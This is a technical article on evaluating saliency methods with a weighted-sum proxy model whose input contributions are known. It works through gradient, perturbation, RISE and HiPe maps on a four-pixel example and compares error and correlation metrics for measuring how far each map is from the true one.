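# The proxy model test for saliency maps: using a summation model with known contributions as ground truth

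## Why a saliency map needs a model whose answer is known

A saliency map assigns each element of a model's input, such as a pixel of a photograph or a word of a sentence, a score that represents how much it mattered to one output of the model. A procedure that produces such a map from a model and an input is called a saliency method, or attribution method. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, mostly to explain neural networks, because a person cannot tell directly from a network's many learned weights why it made a decision.

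Nobody knows how much each input truly contributes to a trained network's output, so nobody can check a saliency map of the network against the true contributions. The proxy model test therefore replaces the network with a much simpler model whose input contributions can be worked out, in the most basic case a weighted sum of the inputs. The tester runs the saliency method on this model and measures how far the resulting map is from the known contributions.

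In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a saliency map to explain why ResNet50, an image classifier, detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" gave its highest scores to the one black sheep. They concluded that the network recognised only the white sheep, and suggested that its training data might have held few black ones. This explanation may well be right, but nothing in the photograph or the prediction confirms it.

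A second method might have produced a different map. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* compares three methods on one network, VGG-16. For a photograph of a dog with a book, which the network labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%, two of the methods marked the dog and some of the area around the book. The third, Grad-CAM, which takes its scores from the network's last convolutional layer, marked only the book. Rejecting the Grad-CAM map would presuppose that the network used the dog to choose its label. For a bowl of ramen, one map marked the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while another marked the egg and the upper part of the bowl. Neither map is obviously wrong, because the network could have recognised a soup bowl from either set of regions.

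Human judgement cannot settle such cases because it measures an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, rather than its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the danger with a judge who receives a prediction about reoffending and an explanation of it. The worst outcome may be an explanation that persuades the judge but misdescribes the model.

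This happens with images too. Guided backpropagation is a saliency method that suppresses some of the signals passing backwards through a network, and its maps show crisp, recognisable objects. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random values and got maps that looked much the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count this result among the strongest criticisms of the method. A map that hardly depends on the weights reveals little about what the network learned, however sensible it looks. No one can observe faithfulness directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, so every test of it relies on an indirect measure with its own assumptions.

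### The methods and their formulas

Here $f(x)$ is the output being explained, usually the score of one class, $x_1, \dots, x_d$ are the elements of the input, and $\phi_i$ is the score of element $i$. Many methods also need a baseline $x'$, an input whose values stand for "absent". No value in a photograph naturally means "absent", so the user has to choose a baseline, such as a black image, the average image of the dataset, a blurred copy, or a set of training images over which the method averages.

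Gradient methods use derivatives of the output with respect to the input. The plain gradient is

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes when element $i$ changes slightly. Some implementations drop the sign.

In a deep network this rate fluctuates sharply between almost identical images. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise $\varepsilon_k$ to the input and averages the gradients of $n$ noisy copies:

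$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The usual advice is about 50 copies, with noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values.

Gradient times input multiplies the rate by the value that is actually there:

$$\phi_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

This turns a statement about sensitivity into a rough estimate of how much of the output the element accounts for.

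Integrated gradients replaces the single derivative with an average over the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients adds up the effect of element $i$ as the whole input fades in from the baseline. The scores sum exactly to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. The baseline matters so much because each score is multiplied by $x_i-x'_i$, so an element equal to its baseline value gets a score of zero whatever the model does with it. With a black baseline, for example, the wool of a black sheep gets scores near zero.

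Perturbation methods hide or alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. Single-pixel occlusion is the simplest:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with element $i$ set to its baseline value. The score is the amount the output loses when that one element disappears.

RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, hides many pixels at once. It multiplies the image by random masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, whose values run from 0 (black) to 1 (untouched), and computes

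$$\phi_i \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_k)\, M_k(i).$$

A pixel scores highly if the output tends to be high when the pixel is visible. The masks start as coarse grids of zeros and ones, which the method smoothly enlarges to image size, so they cover patches rather than isolated pixels.

LIME also hides parts at random, but then fits a small linear model to the results. Let $z_i = 1$ if part $i$ is visible and 0 if not, and let $h(z)$ be the corresponding altered input. As Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set it out, LIME looks for the linear function $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ that minimises

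$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big[f(h(z)) - g(z)\big]^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for samples closer to the original input, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated fits. The coefficients of the fitted function are the saliency scores. For images, the parts are usually superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels. LIME fills a hidden patch with the average of its surroundings.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the elements in the set $S$ have their real values and all others have their baseline values. Then

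$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big],$$

where $\pi$ now runs over all orders of the elements and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of elements that come before $i$. The score is the average effect of adding element $i$, over every order in which one could add the elements. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, which is generally out of reach beyond about 20 elements. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP approximates the values with a regression like LIME's, using a particular choice of weights.

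### Disagreement with and without error

Two small models show how these formulas give different results. The first is a product, $x_1x_2$, which Sarpong and Commey use as their running example. The second is a type of unit found in most neural networks, $\max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, which *Saliency Maps* uses to explain why gradients can vanish. Both use the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0).

| Method | Scores for $x_1x_2$ | Scores for $\max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2)$ |
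|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Single-pixel occlusion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½) | (−½, −½) |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | (−½, −½) |

The product model outputs 1, but the first three methods assign contributions that total 2, because removing either factor reduces the product to 0. In the second model, the inputs have lowered the output from 1 to 0, where it stays flat. Slightly changing or removing either input then leaves the output at 0, so the same three methods find no effect, while the last two methods split the drop equally between the inputs.

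These numbers are all calculated correctly. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, integrated gradients gives (0, 1) for the product, which is also correct because it then explains the step from (1, 0) to (1, 1), in which only the second input changes. Sarpong and Commey conclude that we usually can't say which method is correct until someone specifies the assumptions. That is a fair point about methods with different aims, but a method is still wrong if it doesn't achieve its own aim.

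On real networks, the two kinds of disagreement are mixed together. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods using rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put all elements in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. On images, with the classifier ResNet-18, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP reached 0.90, but they only had to rank superpixels, not single pixels, and the two methods are closely related. Similar methods also agreed on tabular data. For models predicting a defendant's risk score from seven features, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. So agreement between two methods may only mean that their formulas are similar.

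Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered disagreeing explanations of the same prediction. Explanations can disagree even on the sign of a score. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network predicts that a patient has diabetes. SHAP counts the patient's body mass index as evidence against the diagnosis, while integrated gradients counts it as evidence in favour.

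### Three kinds of ground truth

When two saliency maps conflict, a tester needs a ground truth, or reference answer, to call either one wrong. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) distinguish three sources of ground truth: human annotations, controlled data and transparent models.

Annotations are easiest to get for images, because many datasets already include boxes or outlines that people drew around objects. The pointing game, for example, counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box for the right object. This assumes that the network relies on what a person would point to. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a network may recognise cars partly by the road beneath them. A faithful map would then mark the road, and the test would penalise it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation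 methods, therefore treats comparison with human annotations as a measure of plausibility.

In a controlled-data test, the experimenter builds a dataset in which only certain features determine the label, trains a network on it, and expects the map to mark those features. According to *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023), the reasoning is that a complex model will not yield a ground truth but the generator of its training data will. This assumes that the network learned to use the intended features and no others. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two sets of features that this test can confuse, those that determine the label in the data and those that influence the model's prediction. A faithful map shows the features that influence the prediction,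 even where the model has picked up a spurious correlation.

The third source, the white-box check, avoids training-related doubts by using a model whose workings can be inspected. The proxy model test is a check of this kind. If the model's output is a sum of separate terms, those terms are the contributions, so the tester can compare exact amounts rather than only check whether the map highlights the right region. A weighted sum also has derivatives, so the tester can run gradient methods on it as well as perturbation methods. Some transparent models, such as a set of if-then rules, have no useful gradient.

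The white-box check makes two assumptions of its own. The first is that the contributions read from the model are the right standard for the method being tested. Rawal and colleagues object to a common version of the check that treats a linear model's coefficients as the truth, because the coefficients are the same for every input while a saliency map is about one input. Multiplying each coefficient by the corresponding input value meets that objection but introduces a baseline of zero. The second assumption is that a method's behaviour on a transparent model is some evidence of its behaviour on a network.

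Some tests need no ground truth. The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues removes pixels from highest score to lowest and rates a map higher if the predicted probability falls quickly. It can be used on the real network, but the damaged images can cause new classifier errors. Rawal and colleagues also argue that such tests rely on the same assumptions as the perturbation methods they are meant to evaluate.

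### Proxy models and surrogate models

The word "proxy" can be confusing because explanation research uses simple models for two opposite purposes. One is to imitate an existing network. A simple model fitted to approximate the network's outputs is called a surrogate, and its coefficients serve as the explanation. LIME's linear function is a surrogate, and Lundberg and Lee's term "explanation model", meaning any interpretable approximation of the original model, covers the same idea.

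In the proxy model test, the proxy model replaces the network as the model to be explained, but does not imitate it. When the proxy is a weighted sum, the tester applies the saliency method to it just as they would to any network, then uses the known weights to check the result.

The proxy and the surrogate are often both weighted sums, so they can look identical on paper. They can also appear in the same experiment, where LIME fits a surrogate to the proxy and the tester compares the surrogate's coefficients with the proxy's contributions. But a surrogate can imitate the proxy's outputs well and still get the contributions wrong. Carmichael and Scheirer checked this on seven combinations of dataset and transparent model, by correlating how accurately the explanations predicted the model's output with how close their contributions came to the true ones. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20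 to 1.00, so accurate imitation was a good guide to faithfulness in some cases and a poor one in others.

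## The summation model test, step by step

The simplest proxy model is a weighted sum of the input elements:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i.$$

The tester chooses the weights $w$ and the input $x$. Element $i$ contributes $a_i = w_i x_i$, and these contributions form the true map. They add up to exactly $f(x)$.

Next, the tester runs the saliency method on $f$ without giving it the list of weights. Finally, the tester compares the resulting map with the true map, either by eye or by calculating a distance between the two.

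An image of four pixels is small enough to work through by hand:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value $x_i$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight $w_i$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Contribution $a_i$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The output is 4 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 5. The first two pixels are equally bright, but the first contributes twice as much as the second. The third has no effect on the output, and the fourth lowers it.

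Unequal weights make the test stricter. If every weight were 1, the true map would be the image itself, (2, 2, 1, 1), and a procedure that ignored the model and returned the image would get a perfect result. With colour images, a mask usually hides a pixel's red, green and blue values together, so the tester has to add up the three contributions before comparing maps.

*Model agnostic interpretability*, Cooper's 2024 doctoral thesis at the University of St Andrews, introduced the "Proxy Model Test" as a new way to evaluate saliency methods. The university's repository lists the thesis under the name Rumbelow (2024). *Believe The HiPe* (2021), which Cooper wrote with two co-authors, had already used summation as a "proxy model", apparently in the first experiment of this kind under that name. Earlier still, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) worked out what several saliency methods return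 on a linear model.

### Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values on a sum

On a weighted sum, most saliency methods reduce to a short formula, so the tester can predict their maps before running any code.

The derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ for every input, so the gradient map of the four-pixel image is the list of weights, (2, 1, 0, −1). It differs from the true map because it gives the effect of one unit of each pixel's brightness rather than the effect of its actual brightness. If pixel 2 had the value 6, it would contribute more than pixel 1, but pixel 1 would still rank first in the gradient map.

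SmoothGrad averages the gradients at noisy copies of the input. The summation model has the same gradient at every input, so the average is again (2, 1, 0, −1), regardless of the amount of noise or number of copies. The test therefore cannot distinguish SmoothGrad from the plain gradient.

Gradient times input gives $w_i x_i$, which is exactly the true map. This is weak evidence for the method, because for a summation model the method's formula is the same as the definition of the contribution.

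Common versions of two methods that are more complicated on a network also return the true map. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards from layer to layer, and DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. According to *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), these versions are equivalent to gradient times input on networks of ReLU units (which output zero for any negative total) if the network has no constant terms and the baseline is zero. A weighted sum is the simplest such network, with no hidden layers, so the equivalence holds for it too.

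Integrated gradients, single-pixel occlusion and Shapley values all depend on a baseline $x'$, and on a sum they all give

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

The methods reach the same result for different reasons. For integrated gradients, the derivative is $w_i$ at every point between the baseline and the input. For occlusion, the terms for all the other elements cancel. For the Shapley value, adding element $i$ changes the output by the same amount regardless of the order in which elements are added.

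LIME arrives at the same scores if it treats each pixel as a separate part and fills hidden pixels with the baseline. Its altered inputs then have the output

$$f(h(z)) = f(x') + \sum_i w_i\,(x_i-x'_i)\,z_i,$$

which is already a linear function of the visibility indicators $z_i$, so LIME's linear fit can match it perfectly. It needs at least $d+1$ suitably different samples and no penalty on the size of the coefficients. A penalty would shrink the scores towards zero, and the comparison with the true map would reveal by how much. If LIME groups the pixels into superpixels, each score is the total for a superpixel.

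With a baseline of zero, the formula $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ gives the true map, (4, 2, 0, −1). If the method instead replaces hidden pixels with 1.5, the average of the four values, the map becomes (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5). The first two scores shrink to a quarter of their true size, and the last changes sign. Pixel 4 has a negative weight and a value of 1, so replacing it with 1.5 lowers the output by 0.5, and the method gives it a positive score.

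The wrong map would pass a completeness check because its scores add up to 2, the difference between the output for the image (5) and the output for the baseline (3). The mismatch shows only when the map is compared with a true map that assumes a zero baseline. Whether zero is the right choice is a question about both the true map and the method.

Software can introduce the same mismatch by accident. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, point out that RISE usually multiplies its masks with an image after preprocessing, which for their network included subtracting an average colour from every pixel. A hidden pixel then has the value zero, which corresponds to that average colour in the photograph, not to black. The tester has to calculate $w_i x_i$ from the same version of the image that the method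 masks, because using the original photograph when the method masks the preprocessed one produces errors that come from the test.

### What RISE returns on a sum

RISE scores a pixel by the average output over all the random masks that leave it visible. The simplest version hides each pixel independently and keeps it with probability $p$. When pixel $i$ is visible, its own contribution is there in full, and every other contribution is there with probability $p$. The expected score is therefore

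$$\phi_i = a_i + p\sum_{j\neq i} a_j = (1-p)\,a_i + p\,f(x).$$

For pixel 1 and $p=0.5$, this is 4 plus half of (2 + 0 − 1), or 4.5. The full map is (4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 2).

The RISE map ranks the pixels correctly, but it halves the differences between their scores and shifts every score up by $p\,f(x)$, here 2.5. Pixel 3 gets 2.5 although it has no effect, and pixel 4 gets 2 although it lowers the output. A positive RISE score therefore doesn't show that a pixel raised the output, nor does a score of zero show that it had no effect. For a summation model, the tester can recover the true contributions (4, 2, 0, −1) by subtracting $p\,f(x)$ from each score and dividing by $1-p$. Rescaling the map to the range from 0 to 1 for display also removes the shift, but the negative sign of pixel 4 can't be recovered from the rescaled map.

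A wrong baseline can also change the order of the pixels. If RISE replaces hidden pixels with 1.5, the expected map is (4.5, 4.25, 4, 4.25), so the pixel that lowers the output ranks above the one that has no effect.

These are the scores for an unlimited number of masks. In practice, RISE uses a random sample of masks, which adds sampling error. In the four-pixel example, the expected scores of pixels 3 and 4 differ by 0.5. With 100 random masks, the estimate of this difference has a standard error of about 0.48, so RISE would put the two pixels in the wrong order in roughly 15% of runs. With 1,000 masks, this would almost never happen.

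In a larger image, the shift makes the noise much worse. For example, a model might sum all the pixels, each with weight 1, in a 256 × 256 image that is black except for a disc of 800 pixels of value 1. With independent masks and $p=0.5$, the expected score is 400.5 inside the disc and 400 outside it. After 8,000 masks, the standard error of each score is about 4.5, nine times the difference between those expected scores. Most of this error arises because the RISE formula divides by the expected number of masks that leave a pixel visible. A pixel that happens to be visible slightly more often than expected gets a noticeably higher score, because each extra mask adds about 400 to the sum before the division. Dividing by the actual number of masks would cut the error to about 0.2.

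A smaller $p$ also helps, because it reduces the shift and preserves more of the differences between pixels. In the disc example, lowering $p$ from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the difference about three times larger relative to the noise. Brunke and colleagues saw something similar on a trained network. For a photograph of a goldfish, three independent runs of RISE with 32,768 masks each gave clearly different maps at $p=0.5$, but nearly the same map at $p=0.1$. The direction of the effect agrees with the formula, though the cause may be different because a network is not a sum.

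The goldfish was not unusual. Brunke and colleagues repeated the procedure at $p=0.5$ for 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and counted a map as stable if the distance between runs fell below a threshold. Only 389 maps were stable, even though Brunke and colleagues used four times as many masks as Petsiuk and colleagues had used on the same type of network. Comparing repeated runs reveals this kind of noise without any ground truth, but RISE also has an error that is the same in every run, which this comparison cannot detect.

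#### Coarse masks

RISE normally hides larger patches instead of independent pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons: scattered single-pixel changes can affect a network's output erratically, and an image of $H\times W$ pixels has $2^{H\times W}$ possible masks, so many that a good estimate would need more samples. A sum has only the sampling problem, as the disc shows.

Suppose that the masks for the four-pixel image hide pixels 1 and 2 together, and pixels 3 and 4 together. The formula for independent masks then applies to the two cells, whose total contributions are 6 and −1. With $p=0.5$, the map is (5.5, 5.5, 2, 2). The differences within each cell are lost, and no correction can recover them, because every pair of contributions with the same total gives the same map.

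In the full method, RISE also shifts its smoothly enlarged grid by a random distance, so the cells have no fixed borders. Its expected map on a sum is

$$\phi_i = p\,f(x) + \frac{1}{p}\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}\big(M(i),M(j)\big)\,a_j,$$

where $M(i)$ is the mask's value at pixel $i$, and the covariance is large when the masks tend to show or hide two pixels together. The score of a pixel therefore includes the contributions of its neighbours, in proportion to how often they share its fate. Apart from the constant shift, RISE returns a blurred copy of the true map, and the size of the grid cells determines the blur. Petsiuk and colleagues used a grid of 7 × 7, which makes the cells at least 32 pixels wide on an image of 224 × 224 pixels. A single bright dot in the true map would become a patch tens of pixels across.

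Using more masks reduces the sampling noise but not the blur. Reducing the blur requires smaller cells, which increase the noise again. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) describes this trade-off for RISE on image classifiers. With fewer than about six cells per side, the maps settled quickly but were coarse. With more than twelve, they were noisy unless Sakowicz used over 10,000 masks. Because he was working with a network, he could judge the loss of detail only by how the maps looked and by indirect scores. With a summation model, the tester can subtract the true map to see what detail the coarse cells have removed.

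Sakowicz also notes that a random grid may be entirely visible or entirely hidden, and such masks give no information about where the important pixels are. This is rare with 49 cells, but it happens in half of all masks in the four-pixel example, which has only two cells.

### Hierarchical perturbation, and the experiment of 2021

The experiment in *Believe the HiPe* compared RISE with a new method called hierarchical perturbation, or HiPe. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2022) explain in the journal version that RISE wastes many evaluations on regions that hardly affect the output. The user also has to choose the size of the grid and the number of masks without knowing how large the important features are.

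HiPe searches from coarse to fine. On an image of 256 × 256 pixels, it begins with regions 64 pixels wide that overlap by half. For one region at a time, it replaces all the pixels with the region's average value and records how far the output falls. It adds this drop to the score of every pixel in the region, and ignores any rise. It then repeats the process with regions half as wide, but only where the scores reach a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest on the current map, and continues down to regions of 4 × 4 pixels. Cooper and colleagues report that HiPe is more than 20 times faster than earlier methods that need no access to a model's internals.

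HiPe uses this threshold instead of the average score because a single very high score raises the threshold sharply, so the search quickly narrows to a small important region. The summation experiment illustrates this choice. The input was a 256 × 256 pixel image containing blurred spots 4 and 32 pixels in diameter. The proxy model added up the pixels, so the input was also its own true map. The paper shows the maps from RISE with 8,000 masks and from HiPe with each of the two thresholds for visual comparison, but reports no distance or score. The main evaluation of HiPe used trained networks, with the pointing game and the deletion and insertion tests. Insertion, the reverse of deletion, adds pixels from the highest score to the lowest.

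The formulas replace a region with its own average, which does not change the sum of its pixels. If the model only adds up the pixels, its output never falls, and HiPe returns an empty map for every image. The experiment presumably used a different fill value, such as zero, but the paper does not state which.

The result is no better for the four-pixel image, although its unequal weights keep the map from being completely empty. Consider a one-dimensional version of HiPe with a single round and three overlapping regions, covering pixels 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. The two pixels in the first region are equal, as are the two in the last, so replacing them with their average changes nothing. Averaging the middle region lowers the output by 0.5, so the map is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Pixel 1 gets a score of zero even though it contributes 4 of the 5 points of output.

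With a fill of zero, the three regions cause drops of 6, 2 and −1. HiPe discards the negative drop and adds up the others for each pixel, which gives (6, 8, 2, 0). The important half of the image now scores highest, but pixel 2 ranks above pixel 1 because it lies in two regions, while pixel 1, at the edge, lies in only one. Pixel 4 appears to have no effect because HiPe ignores everything that lowers the output. Cooper and colleagues intended this, as they wanted the map to show only evidence for the predicted class, but it still counts as a difference from a true map that has negative contributions.

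The table shows the maps for the four-pixel image. The RISE maps are expected values, so maps from a real run would also contain sampling noise.

| Method | Map | Difference from the true map (4, 2, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | (2, 1, 0, −1) | Weights instead of contributions |
| Gradient times input | (4, 2, 0, −1) | None |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion, Shapley values; baseline 0 | (4, 2, 0, −1) | None |
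| The same three methods; baseline 1.5 | (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | Wrong sizes and one wrong sign |
| RISE, single pixels | (4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 2) | Upward shift, smaller differences |
| RISE, two-pixel cells | (5.5, 5.5, 2, 2) | The same, and detail lost within cells |
| HiPe, one round, average fill | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | Largest contribution missing |
| HiPe, one round, zero fill | (6, 8, 2, 0) | Wrong order, negative contribution missing |

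### Faults that a sum cannot expose

In a sum, removing an element has the same effect whatever else is present. Neural networks rarely behave like this. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that HiPe misses interactions, which are effects that depend on several parts of the input together. Suppose an image has two distant regions, either of which is enough for a network to give "dog" its full score. Hiding only one region doesn't lower the score, so HiPe assigns both regions zero saliency, however finely it searches. The summation model has no interactions, so a method that misses them can still pass the test.

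The other large gap is saturation, where the output has gone flat, as it did for the unit $\max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2)$. To see the effect here, take the same four pixels and weights, but cap the output at 3. The weighted sum is still 5, so the capped model outputs 3. With a baseline of zero, the methods that all returned (4, 2, 0, −1) on the plain sum now give four different maps:

| Method | Map for the capped sum |
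|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Single-pixel occlusion | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (2.4, 1.2, 0, −0.6) |
| Shapley values | (2.5, 1, 0, −0.5) |

The gradient is zero because a slight change to any pixel leaves the weighted sum above 3. Occlusion detects pixel 1, whose removal lowers the sum to 1, but not pixel 2, whose removal lowers it to exactly 3. The last two methods divide the full 3 points among the pixels in slightly different proportions. These differences did not appear on the plain sum, where the methods gave perfect results.

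Masking part of an image changes a sum only by the contributions of the masked pixels, but a classifier may also respond to the shape the mask creates. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a classifier can label an oval patch of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon, whatever the patch contains. A perturbation method that creates such shapes would get misleading outputs from the classifier but correct ones from the sum.

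The summation model cannot test Grad-CAM, which needs a convolutional layer, or guided backpropagation, which needs ReLU units. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* excludes both from its analysis of a linear model because they are not defined for it. Testing them requires a proxy model with at least one convolution, and its contributions cannot be calculated just by multiplying each weight by its input.

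## How the distance from the true map is measured

The RISE map of the four-pixel image, (4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 2), differs from the true map, (4, 2, 0, −1). To compare many methods on many images, a tester needs to express such differences as a number. Every formula for this counts some differences as errors and ignores others, so two reasonable formulas can rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

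In the formulas below, $a_i$ is the true contribution of element $i$, $\phi_i$ is its score in the saliency map, and $d$ is the number of elements.

### Amounts, proportions and ranks

Mean absolute error is the average gap between score and contribution, and mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps:

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i|\phi_i-a_i|, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i(\phi_i-a_i)^2.$$

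Mean absolute error and mean squared error both penalise every wrong amount, even if the map's only fault is that every value is doubled. Squaring gives large errors more weight. In a four-pixel image, one error of 4 and four errors of 1 both give a mean absolute error of 1, but the mean squared error is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Cosine similarity treats the maps as two arrows in $d$-dimensional space and measures the angle between them:

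$$\cos(\phi,a)=\frac{\sum_i\phi_i a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\phi_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}}.$$

The cosine similarity between two maps is 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other and −1 if it is a negative multiple. Multiplying a map by a positive number doesn't change the similarity, but adding the same amount to every score does.

Pearson correlation first subtracts each map's mean, $\bar\phi$ or $\bar a$:

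$$r=\frac{\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation $r$ ignores both a change of scale and a constant offset. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, point out that using it amounts to rescaling both maps to mean 0 and variance 1, then measuring the Euclidean distance between them. The mean squared error between the rescaled maps is $2(1-r)$.

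Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It depends only on the order of the values, so (100, 3, 2, 1) correlates perfectly with (4, 2, 0, −1). In a large image, most of the ranks belong to pixels that hardly matter, and random differences among them can lower the correlation even when the important pixels are in the right order.

The table compares the gradient map (2, 1, 0, −1) and the expected RISE map with the true map. Lower errors and higher similarities mean a closer match.

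| Metric | Gradient | RISE | Closer to the true map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.75 | 1.875 | Gradient |
| Mean squared error | 1.25 | 4.44 | Gradient |
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.77 | Gradient |
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 1.00 | RISE |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Mean absolute error, maps scaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0 | RISE |

The ranking reverses because the RISE map is exactly half the true map plus 2.5. Pearson correlation and rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 both remove the scale and the offset. Cosine similarity removes only the scale, so the offset still lowers RISE's score.

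No scale and offset can turn the gradient map into the true map. The gradient map shows half the true contribution for pixels 1 and 2, whose value is 2, but the full contribution of −1 for pixel 4, whose value is 1. This error is small in absolute terms.

### Scaling the maps first

Saliency methods produce maps in different units, so testers often rescale the maps before comparing them. The scaling can matter as much as the metric. Dividing each map by its largest absolute value preserves signs and keeps zero at zero. The mean absolute error is then 0.06 for the gradient and 0.38 for RISE, which reverses the ranking in the last row of the table.

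Scaling the map to run from 0 to 1 moves the zero point. The true map becomes (1, 0.6, 0.2, 0), so pixel 3, which has no effect, scores 0.2, and pixel 4, which lowers the output, scores 0. The result also depends heavily on the highest and lowest scores, so one outlier can compress all the others into a narrow band.

Pearson correlation in effect gives each map the scale and offset that best fit the true map. On a small image, these two adjustments can hide much of the error. They also hide differences between images. With $p=0.5$, RISE gives a pixel with no effect an expected score of 2.5 when the output is 5, and 10 when the output is 20. Scores cannot be compared between the two images, even though each map can correlate perfectly with its own true map.

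An unscaled error can also hide problems. For the image of a disc in the previous section, the expected RISE map has a mean absolute error of about 400 and a Pearson correlation of 1. A real run with 8,000 masks has about the same error, because the offset accounts for nearly all of it, but its correlation is only about 0.01. Reporting both the error and the correlation separates the offset from the sampling noise.

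If the method's formula predicts the scale and offset, as it does for single-pixel RISE, the tester can remove them with that formula instead of fitting them to the true map. Any remaining error then counts against the method.

### Maps as distributions, and the loss of negative contributions

Some metrics treat each map as a distribution, in which the pixels share a total weight of 1. Let $\hat a_i$ and $\hat\phi_i$ be the weights after this normalisation. Histogram intersection adds up the overlap:

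$$\mathrm{SIM}=\sum_i\min(\hat\phi_i,\hat a_i)=1-\tfrac12\sum_i|\hat\phi_i-\hat a_i|.$$

Kümmerer and colleagues derive the second form, which shows that histogram intersection is closely related to mean absolute error. Histogram intersection penalises misplaced weight, but it doesn't depend on the map's original total or on how far the weight is from where it should be.

Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from information theory and measures how much information is lost when one distribution stands in for another. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, use the version

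$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_i \hat a_i\,\log\!\left(\varepsilon+\frac{\hat a_i}{\varepsilon+\hat\phi_i}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The divergence is 0 for identical maps, apart from the effect of the constant, and has no fixed upper limit. It severely penalises a score near zero where the true contribution is large. Where the true contribution is zero, a positive score costs nothing directly, but it takes weight away from other pixels.

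The choice of $\varepsilon$ affects the divergence. Suppose a pixel holds 10% of the true weight and gets a score of zero. With $\varepsilon=2.2\times10^{-16}$, the value the MIT Saliency Benchmark uses, this pixel adds about 3.4 to the divergence. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, it adds about 0.46.

A distribution has no negative weights, so the tester has to do something with the −1 in the true map. The three obvious options give these histogram intersections:

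| Treatment of negative values | Gradient | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Set them to zero | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Take absolute values | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Shift each map so that its lowest value is zero | 0.94 | 1.00 |

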